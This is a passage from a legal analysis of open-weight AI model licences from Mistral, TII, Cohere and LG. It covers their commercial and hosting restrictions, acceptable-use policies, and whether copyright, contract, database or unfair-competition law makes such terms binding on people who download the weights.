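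Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) sets rules on harm for the products on its platform, but excludes its open-source models and products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. The rules that apply to a user can therefore depend on where the model runs. On NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-2-large-instruct* page, for instance, users agree to an acceptable use policy in addition to the Research License.

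Mistral also left much of the safety work on its downloadable models to users. According to Mistral AI's *Model weights* documentation, the models were not tuned for safety, so that users could test and refine moderation for their own purposes. A company can reasonably choose to do that, but the licence's lack of use restrictions then matters more, because the models were not trained to refuse requests.

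#### Modified models and outputs

Mistral claims no ownership of the model's outputs, and unlike LG it does not claim to own users' modifications. Users may publish a fine-tuned version under their own terms if they mark it as modified and leave Mistral's terms in force for the original material. However, the research limit also applies to modified models and their outputs. A student can fine-tune Mistral Large 2 on court judgments and release the result under a different licence, but a law firm still can't use it.

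Mistral allows only reasonable use of its name to describe and credit the model, and forbids users to imply that it endorses their version. LG, by contrast, requires modified models to carry the EXAONE name.

The Research License does not ban building competing models. A university team could train its own chatbot on Mistral Large 2's answers, while LG's terms might well forbid doing the same with EXAONE's. It is less clear whether the team could later sell the chatbot, because the licence limits use of the answers to research. Mistral's definition of a derivative also includes any "work based on the Mistral Model", which might cover a model trained on those answers.

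#### Ending the licence, disputes and commercial use

Mistral can end the Research License only if the user breaches it, so a research group that follows the rules has more security than it would under LG's licence. Unlike Cohere, Mistral does not give users 30 days to fix a breach. Once Mistral ends the licence, the user must stop using the model and permanently delete every copy.

The licence also ends automatically if the user sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes the user's intellectual property. A newspaper publisher studying Mistral Large 2 for non-commercial research would lose its permission on the day it sued Mistral over its articles in the training data.

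As with LG, users must cover the developer's losses from claims over their use of the model. French law governs the licence, and only the courts of Paris can hear disputes.

A company that wants to run Mistral Large 2 itself for business has to contact Mistral and buy a commercial licence. Mistral has complete discretion over whether to grant one, and the Research License gives no price.

### Mistral's return to Apache 2.0

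By 2025 Mistral was using three licences at once. Its documentation listed ten models or model families under Apache 2.0, among them Mistral Small, Mistral Nemo and Mixtral 8x22B. Codestral was under the Non-Production License. Ministral 8B, Mistral Large and Pixtral Large were under the Research License.

Commercial value explains Mistral's choice of licence better than the risk of misuse does. Ministral 8B, with 8 billion parameters, had a restrictive licence, while anyone could use the far larger Mixtral 8x22B for any purpose. Mistral had also given revenue as its reason for writing a restrictive licence.

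When Mistral released Mistral Small 3 in January 2025, it announced that it would use Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models and gradually move away from the Research License. It released Mistral Large 3, its largest model at 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry. Companies that had needed Mistral's permission to run Large 2 no longer needed it to run Large 3, which is more than five times the size.

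### Devstral 2 and the revenue threshold

In the same month, Mistral put a new kind of restriction on Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. Mistral called the licence a "modified MIT license", but unlike the standard MIT text, it gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month. VentureBeat pointed out that such a company can't use the model, even internally, without a separate licence.

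The limit of $20 million a month is $240 million a year, so most small and medium-sized companies are well below it. The hotel software firm could let all its programmers use Devstral 2 every day, which the Non-Production License forbade for Codestral. An insurer that takes in $50 million a month could not even test Devstral 2.

The threshold counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a five-person subsidiary of a car manufacturer is excluded while an independent company with 500 employees may not be. It applies to monthly revenue, so a toy retailer that takes in $15 million in most months and $30 million in December would exceed it every December. There is no sliding scale, so a company that pays nothing just under the threshold has to negotiate once it goes over.

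VentureBeat reports that the rule also applies to fine-tuned and redistributed versions, whoever hosts them. A start-up may therefore build a programming tool on Devstral 2, but a large bank would need a licence from Mistral to install the tool on its own servers. The start-up could lose its best customers as a result, a risk that is hard to see from the licence's name, "modified MIT".

Mistral Medium 3.5 also has a modified MIT licence. It's unclear whether Mistral's rules on harm apply to that model's weights. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the model card makes Mistral's online terms the usage policy for both the weights and the API. But the Usage Policy excludes Mistral's open-source models and anything that runs on a customer's own machines. To find out whether a use is forbidden, a developer would have to ask Mistral which document takes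 priority.

### Mistral Large 4 and the hosting limit

Mistral announced its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters. Mistral used the word "open-weight" six times in the announcement, but Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "coming soon". Mistral released the weights on 29 October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

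Mistral wrote another variation on the MIT licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, rather than returning to Apache 2.0. Under this licence, which KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes, almost anyone may use, change, retrain and share the model, for profit or not. Companies that sell "Model as a Service" need a separate licence from Mistral, whatever their revenue. The term covers services that let outsiders reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and give them meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data.

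The hotel software firm could use Large 4 for free as a coding assistant and in a program it sells to hotels, with a button that summarises guest reviews. It would need a licence to sell other companies direct access to Large 4.

It is harder to tell whether a firm needs a licence for a product with an open chat box. Suppose the firm adds a chat assistant for hotel managers, who can type whatever they like. The assistant is part of a larger product, which suggests that the firm needs no licence, but the managers have considerable control over the inputs. The licence does not define "meaningful control", and KIberblick advises developers of such products to ask Mistral first.

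According to KIberblick, a company that sells hosted models, or has an affiliate that does, needs Mistral's permission for every commercial use of Large 4. Read literally, this rule would stop a cloud company from using Large 4 without permission as a coding assistant for its own staff, even if it never offered the model to customers. KIberblick elsewhere describes internal use as free, so Mistral may not have intended this.

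A limit on hosting affects a large part of the market for a model of this size. The standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, so most teams will have to use a data centre or a hosting company. Mistral can therefore earn money from the model's popularity without deciding which of thousands of ordinary businesses are using it commercially.

#### Cyberattacks and agents

KIberblick's account of the licence includes no rules on harmful use, although Mistral acknowledged after the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems. Mistral planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. Users who run their own copy will get those improvements only if they download a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do.

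Mistral relies on the model's training instead. *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in cybersecurity tests. By Mistral's measurements, Kimi K3 refuses 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. This training protects against casual misuse, probably better than a sentence in a licence would. But, as with K-EXAONE 2.0, users may lawfully retrain the model to stop refusing.

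Mistral also promotes Large 4 for agentic coding, in which the model works through a task by itself, running commands and reacting to the results. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use agents built on Large 4 to look for vulnerabilities in their own applications. The same agents could attack someone else's application. A clause limiting them to systems that the operator owns or has permission to test would barely affect legitimate customers, and it would give Mistral clear grounds to end an attacker's licence.

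### The Falcon royalty

TII's models are called Falcon. In May 2023, it released the weights of Falcon-40B, which has 40 billion parameters, under the TII Falcon LLM License, which it had adapted from Apache 2.0. Research and personal use were free. Businesses paid nothing if the revenue attributable to the model was below $1 million a year. Above that, they needed an agreement with TII, with a default royalty of 10%.

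A company that earned $3 million a year from a translation service running on Falcon-40B would owe $200,000 if the 10% royalty applied only to revenue above the $1 million threshold, and $300,000 if it applied to all the revenue. The method of calculation matters most to companies just above the threshold. On revenue of $1.1 million, the royalty would be $10,000 by the first method and $110,000 by the second.

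Working out which revenue was "attributable" to the model would often be harder. The translation service exists only because of Falcon, so all its revenue counts. But if a hotel chain used Falcon to write booking confirmations, hardly any of its guests would be paying for that, and TII and the hotel could easily disagree about what share of the revenue to count. TII would also have needed access to the company's accounts. Mistral avoided this problem with Devstral 2 by counting a company's total revenue, which is much easier to establish, but its rule excludes a big company that makes only trivial use of the model.

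TII dropped the royalty on 31 May 2023, within days of releasing Falcon-40B, and put the model under Apache 2.0, so it had little chance to find out how well the royalty would work. Under the new licence, the translation company would have owed no royalty, however much it earned.

### Falcon-180B and hosting

TII became more restrictive again with Falcon-180B, which it released in September 2023. Companies could use the model commercially without paying a royalty, so a bank could run it for its own staff. They needed separate permission to offer it to others as a hosted service, as a cloud company would by selling access through an API.

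Mistral adopted much the same arrangement for Large 4 three years later. Both models were very large for their time, so hosting companies stood to profit from work that someone else had paid for.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) sorts the licences of models on a public ranking into proprietary, open-weight and open-source. It puts the Falcon-180B licence in the open-weight group, along with the Mistral Research License and CC-BY-NC. The grouping is fair, since none of these licences is open source, but they differ greatly in practice. The bank could use Falcon-180B in its business for free, while the other two licences would have forbidden such use.

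### A use policy that can change after download

The Falcon-180B licence also introduced an acceptable use policy. It forbids four kinds of use:

- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming children or other living beings
- spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- defaming or harassing people.

TII's policy is much shorter than Cohere's and more precise than LG's. LG's licence forbids generating false information, whereas TII forbids it only if there is intent to harm. Like Cohere's policy, TII's does not name weapons or malware, though its ban on harming living beings could cover some weapons work.

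TII kept a use policy for its later models. The licences for Falcon 2 and Falcon 3, both from 2024, and Falcon-H1, from May 2025, combine terms adapted from Apache 2.0 with an acceptable use policy and require no royalty.

TII publishes the policy on its website, and the Falcon-180B licence allows TII to update it. Suppose a clinic downloads Falcon-180B and builds a tool that helps nurses sort patients by urgency. A year later, TII adds a ban on medical use to the policy. If the new policy applies to existing users, the clinic has to stop using the tool or breach the licence, even though its copy of the model hasn't changed. The clinic might not know about the ban unless someone has been checking TII's website.

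The clinic could argue that it accepted the old policy and that TII can't change the terms alone. Its chances would depend on the licence's wording and on which country's law applied, since legal systems differ in how far they let one party change a contract. Both sides would also need to prove what the policy said on a given date, which is difficult if nobody kept a copy.

There is a good argument for letting TII make such changes, because nobody can foresee every misuse when a model comes out. If researchers discovered that Falcon-180B was unusually good at helping people make a poison, TII could forbid that use for everyone without issuing a new licence. But the clinic would be much more likely to read the new rule than someone trying to make the poison. A fairer licence would let the developer ban use for serious crimes immediately, but give existing users notice and some time to adapt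 before any other change.

Cohere's undated policy raises the same problem, as does LG's right to rewrite its whole licence.

TII had to rewrite Apache 2.0 to include its use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the standard Apache text does not accommodate use restrictions. The licence grants broad rights unconditionally, sets out all the conditions for redistribution, and does not require recipients to accept anything. A developer that releases a model under plain Apache 2.0 and posts a separate use policy therefore has a weak claim that the policy binds anyone. TII's approach is legally sounder, but a user who hears that a Falcon licence is "based on Apache 2.0" may wrongly assume that it does not restrict use.

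### The four developers compared

The table separates the terms that protect each developer's revenue from the terms on harm. It leaves out the first Falcon-40B licence, which lasted only days.

| Developer and licence | Example | Terms that protect revenue | Terms on harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, CC-BY-NC with addendum | Command A | Non-commercial use only; no commercial synthetic data | Duty to obey the law; five categories of abuse |
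| LG, EXAONE licence 1.2 | EXAONE 4.0 | Research and education only; no competing models; LG owns modified models | Duty to obey the law; broad ban on causing harm |
| Mistral, Non-Production License | Codestral | Testing, research, evaluation and personal use only | No list |
| Mistral, Research License | Mistral Large 2 | Non-commercial research only | No list |
| Mistral, modified MIT | Devstral 2 | No use by companies with revenue above $20 million a month | No list |
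| Mistral, Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Mistral Large 4 | Companies that sell hosted models need a separate licence | No list |
| TII, Falcon-180B licence | Falcon-180B | No hosted service without permission | Duty to obey the law; three kinds of harm |
| TII, later Falcon licences | Falcon 3 | No royalty | Acceptable use policy |
| Apache 2.0 | Command A+, K-EXAONE 2.0, Mistral Large 3, Falcon-40B | None | None |

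The developers wrote the terms on revenue more carefully than the rules on harm. Mistral specified a dollar amount for Devstral 2 and defined hosting precisely for Large 4. The rules on harm are mostly general, and none of them mentions weapons development or cyberattacks.

None of these terms limits autonomous use. A user may give a model control of a computer, a bank account or a laboratory instrument without human approval of its actions, a log or a way to stop it. The rules on harm still apply if an agent does something forbidden, such as fraud. Cohere's ban on passing off generated content as human would also cover an agent that pretended to be a person in e-mails. But these rules apply only to particular harmful acts, so a user who runs an agent carelessly, with no harmful purpose, may not breach anything until something goes wrong.

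All four developers have moved towards allowing commercial use. TII was the first, in 2023. Mistral's largest model became free for businesses in December 2025, and Cohere and LG followed with their main models in 2026. Some releases went against this trend. Devstral 2 excludes large companies, Mistral Large 4 is more restrictive than Large 3, and Cohere returned to a non-commercial licence for North Small Translate. Mistral's newer restrictions apply mainly to the companies most able to pay and don't affect most businesses.

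Other developers have also switched between licence types. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes how Stable Diffusion went from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The paper suggests that developers do think about misuse but are unsure about restrictions that no court has tested and that vary between licences.

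The four developers' rules on harmful use have changed in different ways. TII added restrictions after briefly using a plain Apache licence and still had them in 2025. None of the Mistral licences compared here contains a list of harmful uses. Cohere and LG have moved to Apache 2.0, so their most capable open-weight models have fewer restrictions on misuse than their weaker models from 2024 and 2025.

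## Whether the terms bind the people who download the weights

A person who downloads weights and clicks "agree" has probably made a contract with the developer. Someone who gets the same file from a friend has usually agreed to nothing, so the developer needs a right that applies without an agreement, such as copyright. No American precedent settles whether copyright covers weights, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes protection as unlikely.

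The most detailed case against relying on these licences is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They argue that developers probably own no copyright in their weights. If so, American courts may refuse to enforce a contract that substitutes for copyright, and a contract would not bind third parties anyway. Their argument is about American law, but Cohere, LG, Mistral and TII are all based elsewhere, so parts of it apply to them only when they sue in the United States.

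### Copyright in the weights

To win a copyright case in the United States, a developer must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant did something reserved to the owner, such as copying or distributing the work. A court can then order the defendant to stop and to pay damages or hand over profits, even if the defendant never saw the licence.

Model weights may not have a valid copyright, because American law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged that rule by trying to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had produced on its own. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

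Henderson and Lemley think weights have the same problem as the picture. Training starts from random numbers, and an algorithm adjusts billions of them until the model's predictions improve. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody chooses the individual numbers. The Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar.

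Developers can reasonably distinguish Thaler's case, which concerned works made without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", in the words of his petition, quoted in Morgan Lewis's *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Cohere's staff select data, write sample answers and decide how the model should behave. They don't set each weight, but a photographer doesn't place each speck of light either, and the Supreme Court accepted copyright in a photograph in 1884. The comparison is imperfect, because a photographer can see and compose the picture, while an engineer doesn't know what any particular weight should be. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's appeal doesn't settle the matter, because it was not a ruling on the merits, as Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question*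 points out.

Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. American copyright excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights are in effect instructions for a very long calculation. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also numbers that make a machine work, but Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. This distinction depends on authorship, so a court that saw enough human creativity in training might reject both the functionality argument and the authorship argument.

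*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, is more categorical and describes copyright's response to what models learn as "refusal" rather than ambiguity. That seems too confident, since no court has settled the question, but a developer suing in the United States would still be more likely to lose than win. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars with similar doubts about Canadian and EU law, under which Cohere and Mistral might prefer to sue.

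#### Training data and code

If the weights have no copyright of their own, a developer might claim that they contain copyrighted material. Henderson and Lemley consider three versions of this claim.

American copyright law protects a training dataset as a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. Downloading everything available on the web does not qualify, though careful filtering might. Even then, the developer would have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the dataset, and weights, which are numbers, rarely resemble a collection of web pages.

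A developer could train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, and then argue that every copy of the weights contains a copy of that text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would make this argument in court, because authors and publishers are suing AI companies on the same theory.

European courts disagree about that theory. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes two rulings made within days of each other in November 2025. A Munich court held that storing song lyrics in a model's parameters counts as reproducing them, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image model was an infringing copy of its photographs. Getty's case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases*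 (2026).

Neither court decided who owns the weights, but the rulings create a risk for users. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that if a model contains a copy of a protected work, downloading the weights makes another copy. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in weights a fixed copy, though the paper notes that the Office cites no case for this. A licence from Cohere or Mistral would not protect the user, because neither company can license somebody else's lyrics.

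People write the software that runs a model, so copyright probably covers it. But users can run most open models with other software, so they don't need to copy the developer's.

### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects the weights, a user who breaks the licence does not always infringe it. They may infringe by using the weights in a way the licence does not permit, but not merely by breaking a promise attached to the permission. Similarly, if a farmer lets people cross a field on foot and asks them to phone afterwards, someone who drives a tractor across is trespassing, but a walker who forgets to phone has only broken a promise.

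If a term in a copyright licence is a condition of the permission to copy, a user who copies the work without meeting it infringes copyright. If the term is a promise (lawyers call it a covenant), a user who breaks it keeps the permission, and the developer can sue only for breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model trains. Katzer's company had copied files into its own product without the credits and notices that the licence required. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that these requirements were conditions, partly because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them. The decision made it much easier to enforce open-source licences.

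*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a bot, sold by MDY, that played the online game *World of Warcraft* for its users. Blizzard's terms banned bots. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit treated the ban as a promise, so players who used the bot broke their agreement without infringing Blizzard's copyright. A breach infringes copyright only if it is connected to an act that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work.

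Applied to the four developers' licences, the two cases suggest the following sorting, assuming that copyright exists at all.

| Developer and clause | Likely kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere: non-commercial use only | Condition | Limits the permission to copy and share |
| Cohere: keep credits and notices when sharing | Condition | Close to the terms in *Jacobsen* |
| Cohere: no phishing or harassment | Worded as a condition, but perhaps only a promise | The harm has little to do with copying the weights |
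| LG: names of modified models begin with "EXAONE" | Probably a condition | Applies when a user shares an adapted copy |
| LG: no competing models | Mostly a promise | Training on outputs need not copy the weights |
| LG: cover LG's losses and legal costs | Promise | A duty to pay money |
| Mistral Large 2: research only | Condition | Limits the permission itself |
| Devstral 2: no use by companies above the revenue limit | Condition | Such companies never receive permission |
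| TII: no hosting of Falcon-180B without permission | Unclear | The host copies the weights, but its customers receive only answers |
| TII: no false information meant to harm others | Probably a promise | The harm comes from the text, not from copying the model |

Starting *World of Warcraft* always copied the game into the computer's memory, but that did not make the ban on bots a condition of the licence. This counts against a developer's possible argument that, because running a model always copies the weights into memory, every forbidden use involves forbidden copying.

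Cohere has a better argument for copyright infringement than Blizzard had, because a breach of its licence automatically ends the user's permission. If someone uses Command A for phishing and later loads it again, the new copy is unlicensed. An American court might accept this argument, or it might see the termination clause as an attempt to turn every licence term into a copyright rule.

The distinction comes from American cases. French law would decide the effect of Mistral's research limit, and Korean law that of LG's terms.

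### How courts have read non-commercial terms

Courts have interpreted the Creative Commons wording that Cohere uses, but in disputes about textbooks and photographs. Great Minds, a non-profit publisher, sells a mathematics curriculum called Eureka Math and also offers it free under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Some school districts paid FedEx to print copies. Great Minds demanded a royalty, arguing that FedEx was making a profit, and sued in 2016 when FedEx refused.

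In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled against a publisher that objected to FedEx charging schools to copy material licensed for non-commercial use. Great Minds argued that FedEx received its own licence along with the files and broke it by charging. The court held that the schools were using the material non-commercially and could hire someone to help. It reasoned that, on the publisher's theory, every teacher who handled the worksheets would also need to be a separate licensee. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result for Office Depot in 2019. In both cases, the parties agreed that a copy shop acting for itself could not have made the copies for profit.

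By the same reasoning, a university that studies Command A for non-commercial research can probably pay a cloud company to run it. A hosting company that sells access to the model to anyone has a weaker argument. The Second Circuit distinguished FedEx, which sold a copying service, from the copy shops in earlier cases, which had sold ready-made sets of course readings.

The Second Circuit expected the licensor to state any limit it wanted. Creative Commons' short definition of "non-commercial" leaves many gaps, which a court may fill in the user's favour. Mistral's and LG's longer definitions leave fewer gaps.

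The Great Minds cases are less useful on whether a licence binds anyone. *Copyshop Covered By "Non-Commercial" Creative Commons License* (2017), a post on Eric Goldman's blog about the first ruling against Great Minds, notes that nobody had contested the licence's enforceability, so the court did not discuss how such a licence is formed or which terms are conditions. Copyright in the textbooks was also never in doubt.

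Two German courts disagreed about what "non-commercial" means in a Creative Commons licence. Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster, had used a photograph under such a licence on its website. In March 2014 the Cologne Regional Court held that the term covered only private use, so the broadcaster had broken the licence. That reading would have excluded almost every university. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected it in October 2014, finding the term too unclear to exclude a public broadcaster and interpreting it against the licensor.

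Deutschlandradio still lost, because it had cropped the photographer's name out of the photograph. The court ordered it to stop but awarded no damages for the use, since the photographer had offered the picture free for non-commercial purposes. Similarly, a developer that gives its weights to researchers for free might get an order against a university that removes its notices, but little or no money.

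### Contract

A developer that has no copyright in the weights can still make a contract with users. To enforce it, the developer must show that the user agreed to the terms and broke them. To recover money, it must also show a loss.

Agreement is easy to prove at a gated download. Most American courts enforce online terms if the site gives users reasonable notice of them, and a box they must tick gives that notice. Agreement is harder to prove when people get the files elsewhere, often without the terms. Henderson and Lemley found a Hugging Face page, run by Stability AI itself, that let visitors use one of the company's models but did not link to any terms.

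For commercial use, a court can measure the developer's loss by the price of a paid licence. If a company secretly used Command A for two years when it should have paid Cohere $50,000 a year, Cohere can ask for $100,000. Harmful use usually causes the developer no measurable loss. When a hobbyist uses a model to harass a neighbour, the harm falls on the neighbour, apart from perhaps some bad publicity for Cohere. Cohere could ask the court to order the hobbyist to stop, but the neighbour would probably get such an order sooner under harassment law.

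Courts can also order a party to do what it promised. Heather Meeker's *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) describes a case in which the Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio under an open-source licence, making only a contract claim. The Conservancy had not written the software, and it asked for the source code rather than damages. Vizio tried to move the case to federal court as a copyright matter and failed. Meeker adds that courts rarely make such orders, even in contract cases.

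#### When federal law overrides the contract

Henderson and Lemley's most disputed argument concerns pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. US contract law is mostly state law. Congress deliberately left some material, such as facts and ideas, outside copyright so that everyone could use it. If a company could restrict that material by posting terms on a website, it would have control similar to copyright that Congress had declined to grant.

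*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the developers' best precedent. ProCD sold telephone listings on disc and forbade buyers of the cheap version to use them commercially. Zeidenberg did so anyway. The Seventh Circuit enforced the term, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who agree to it, while copyright affects everyone. Many courts follow the decision. The dispute closely resembles one over a non-commercial licence on weights that have no copyright.

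The Second Circuit takes a stricter view. The website Genius published song lyrics it did not own and forbade visitors to copy them. When Google displayed its transcriptions, Genius sued for breach of contract, and in 2022 the court held that federal law overrode the claim. Henderson and Lemley consider this case almost the same as distillation.

A California federal judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had sued a company for collecting and selling public posts from its social network. Alsup objected that X did not own the posts and was using standard terms to control others' use of them. In a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, Guy Rub welcomed the ruling. He explained that Alsup had asked whether the contract undermined federal policy, and so avoided a line of Ninth Circuit decisions that favoured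 enforcing contracts.

Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) suggests that X might have done better if it had owned the posts or held an exclusive licence to them. This would be of little help to model developers, because a developer that owns copyright in its weights can sue for infringement and has less need of a contract, and a developer without any such rights is no better off than X was.

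A 2026 ruling in the same federal district favours the developers. Reddit had sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), Judge Trina Thompson disagreed on 30 March. She held that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping imposed duties beyond those in the Copyright Act, and sent the case back to state court. A non-commercial term on weights could survive a similar challenge on the same reasoning. However, Thompson was deciding only which court should hear the case, and did not find that Anthropic had broken any agreement.

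#### Which terms survive

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be the terms most likely to be pre-empted by copyright law, and some use restrictions to be the least likely. A rule against impersonating real people protects privacy and reputation, which copyright does not, so a court could treat it as protecting a different kind of right. Non-commercial terms fall in between because they resemble a demand for payment, which courts often enforce, but also restrict copying.

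Under *MDY*, copyright best enforces the terms closest to copying, such as non-commercial limits and notice requirements. Bans on harmful uses such as fraud or harassment are furthest from copying, so they depend heavily on contract, which binds only people who accepted the terms. A malicious user can avoid accepting them by downloading the file somewhere else.

An American court might also treat LG's ban on competing models as copyright misuse. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), an American appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the owner's licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. A similar ruling against LG could defeat its copyright claims over other breaches as well, at least until it dropped the ban.

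Pre-emption is a defence under American law, so it would probably do little to help a student who had accepted LG's terms and faced an arbitrator in Seoul, or a company that Mistral sued in Paris. LG or Mistral might still need a court in the user's own country to enforce the award or judgment.

### The EU database right

Unlike the United States, the EU gives someone who invests substantially in a database the right to stop others from extracting or reusing all or a large part of it for 15 years. This right, created by the Database Directive of 1996, requires no creativity and applies even to people who never agreed to any terms. National courts can order an infringer to stop and to pay damages.

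Developers outside the EU generally cannot use the EU database right. It belongs to database makers who are nationals or residents of a member state, and to companies formed under a member state's law that also have a sufficient base in the EU. Mistral qualifies, but Cohere, LG and TII do not in their own names, unless the EU has extended the right to their countries by agreement. A European subsidiary could claim the right only if it had itself taken the initiative and the financial risk of making the database.

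Even Mistral would struggle to show that its weights are a database. The EU Database Directive covers collections of independent items that a user can access individually. A program can read out a single weight, but the EU's Court of Justice expects an item to keep some informative value when separated from the rest. A weight of 0.0132 from the middle of Mistral Large 2 has no informative value by itself, whereas a customer's address is still useful outside the customer list.

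The court has also held that only money spent on obtaining, checking or presenting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. Mistral spent heavily on computing to create its weights. It has a better argument for its training dataset, which it collected, but people who download the weights do not receive it.

LG could try to rely on the database right in its home country, South Korea. That right also protects collections of items that users can retrieve individually, so the same objection would probably apply to the weights.

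### Trade secrets, hacking laws and unfair competition

A trade secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and a defendant who obtained, disclosed or used it improperly. A successful claimant can get damages and an order against further use. The claim fails for weights on a public website because they are not secret. Gating the download would help only if everyone given access had to keep the files confidential, and Cohere expressly lets users share them. The developer can still protect what it has not published, such as its training data or a stronger model.

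Removing a model's safety training probably does not break American laws against bypassing digital locks or hacking. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards, or fine-tuning it to avoid them, does not count as breaking a copyright lock. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer does not commit hacking merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose, and a person who has downloaded a whole model already has access to all of it.

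Chinese law offers developers another route. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, used pictures its artists drew by hand to train a model that turned users' selfies into cartoon characters. A rival, Yiruike, released an app with a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found their structure and some of their parameters highly similar, and Yiruike could not show any substantial difference.

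On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin under China's law against unfair competition. It held that copyright law did not protect Douyin's model, according to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Douyin won because it had invested heavily in the model and a competitor had used it without permission.

This is the clearest ruling so far that a company can have a legal interest in weights without copyright or a contract. But Douyin had not published its weights. A developer that had done so would need to persuade a court that breaking its licence was dishonest in the same way, and would probably have little chance against a hobbyist who does not compete with it. In the United States, Henderson and Lemley expect federal law to override most unfair competition claims based on copying.

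### A accepts the terms and B does not

A, a student in Chicago, logs in to Hugging Face, accepts Cohere's terms and downloads Command A. She then posts the files on another site under the label "MIT", without the licence or Cohere's name. B, a software company in Hamburg, finds them there and uses them to build a paid customer service tool. Nobody at B has visited Cohere's page.

#### What Cohere can claim against A

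Cohere has a good contract claim against A because she was allowed to repost the files without charge but not to remove the notices. Chicago is in the Seventh Circuit, which decided *ProCD*, so pre-emption is less likely to protect her there than in New York. Cohere would still have trouble recovering much money. A earned nothing, and Cohere would have to prove that B would otherwise have bought a licence and that A is legally responsible for that loss. Even if Cohere proved both, A probably could not pay the damages.

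If copyright protects the weights, Cohere can also sue A for infringement, because the duty to keep the notices is probably a condition, as in *Jacobsen*. A court could order her to take the files down. Her rights under the licence would have ended automatically when she posted the files, although she could get them back by correcting the post within 30 days of discovering the breach.

#### What Cohere can claim against B

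Cohere has no obvious contract with B, because B did not know about the offer that the licence makes to every recipient. Cohere could send B the licence. If B then kept using the model, Cohere might argue that B had accepted the offer by its conduct.

Whether that works depends on copyright. If German law protects the weights, B needed permission to copy them, and the only permission available is Cohere's licence, which excludes B's paid product. If B accepts the licence, its product breaches the terms; otherwise, B is copying without permission. A could not give B rights that she did not have, though B's honest belief in the MIT label might reduce what it owes.

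If German law does not protect the weights, B needs no permission from Cohere to use them. Its continued use then does not show that it has accepted any terms, and it can probably ignore the letter. Cohere could try a claim under unfair competition law, which would be stronger if B sold a rival language model than if it sold customer service software. Cohere cannot claim the EU database right, and it cannot rely on trade secret law because the weights are no longer secret.

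B might face more legal risk from songwriters than from Cohere. The Munich ruling against OpenAI was about lyrics that a model had memorised. If Command A has also memorised lyrics, B's copy could infringe the songwriters' rights even if Cohere has no rights in it.

#### The same files from LG or Mistral

If A had reposted EXAONE 4.0 without its licence, LG could end her rights, demand that she destroy her copies and take her to arbitration in Seoul. B never agreed to arbitrate, so LG would have to sue it in an ordinary court, probably in Germany, where LG would have the same trouble as Cohere.

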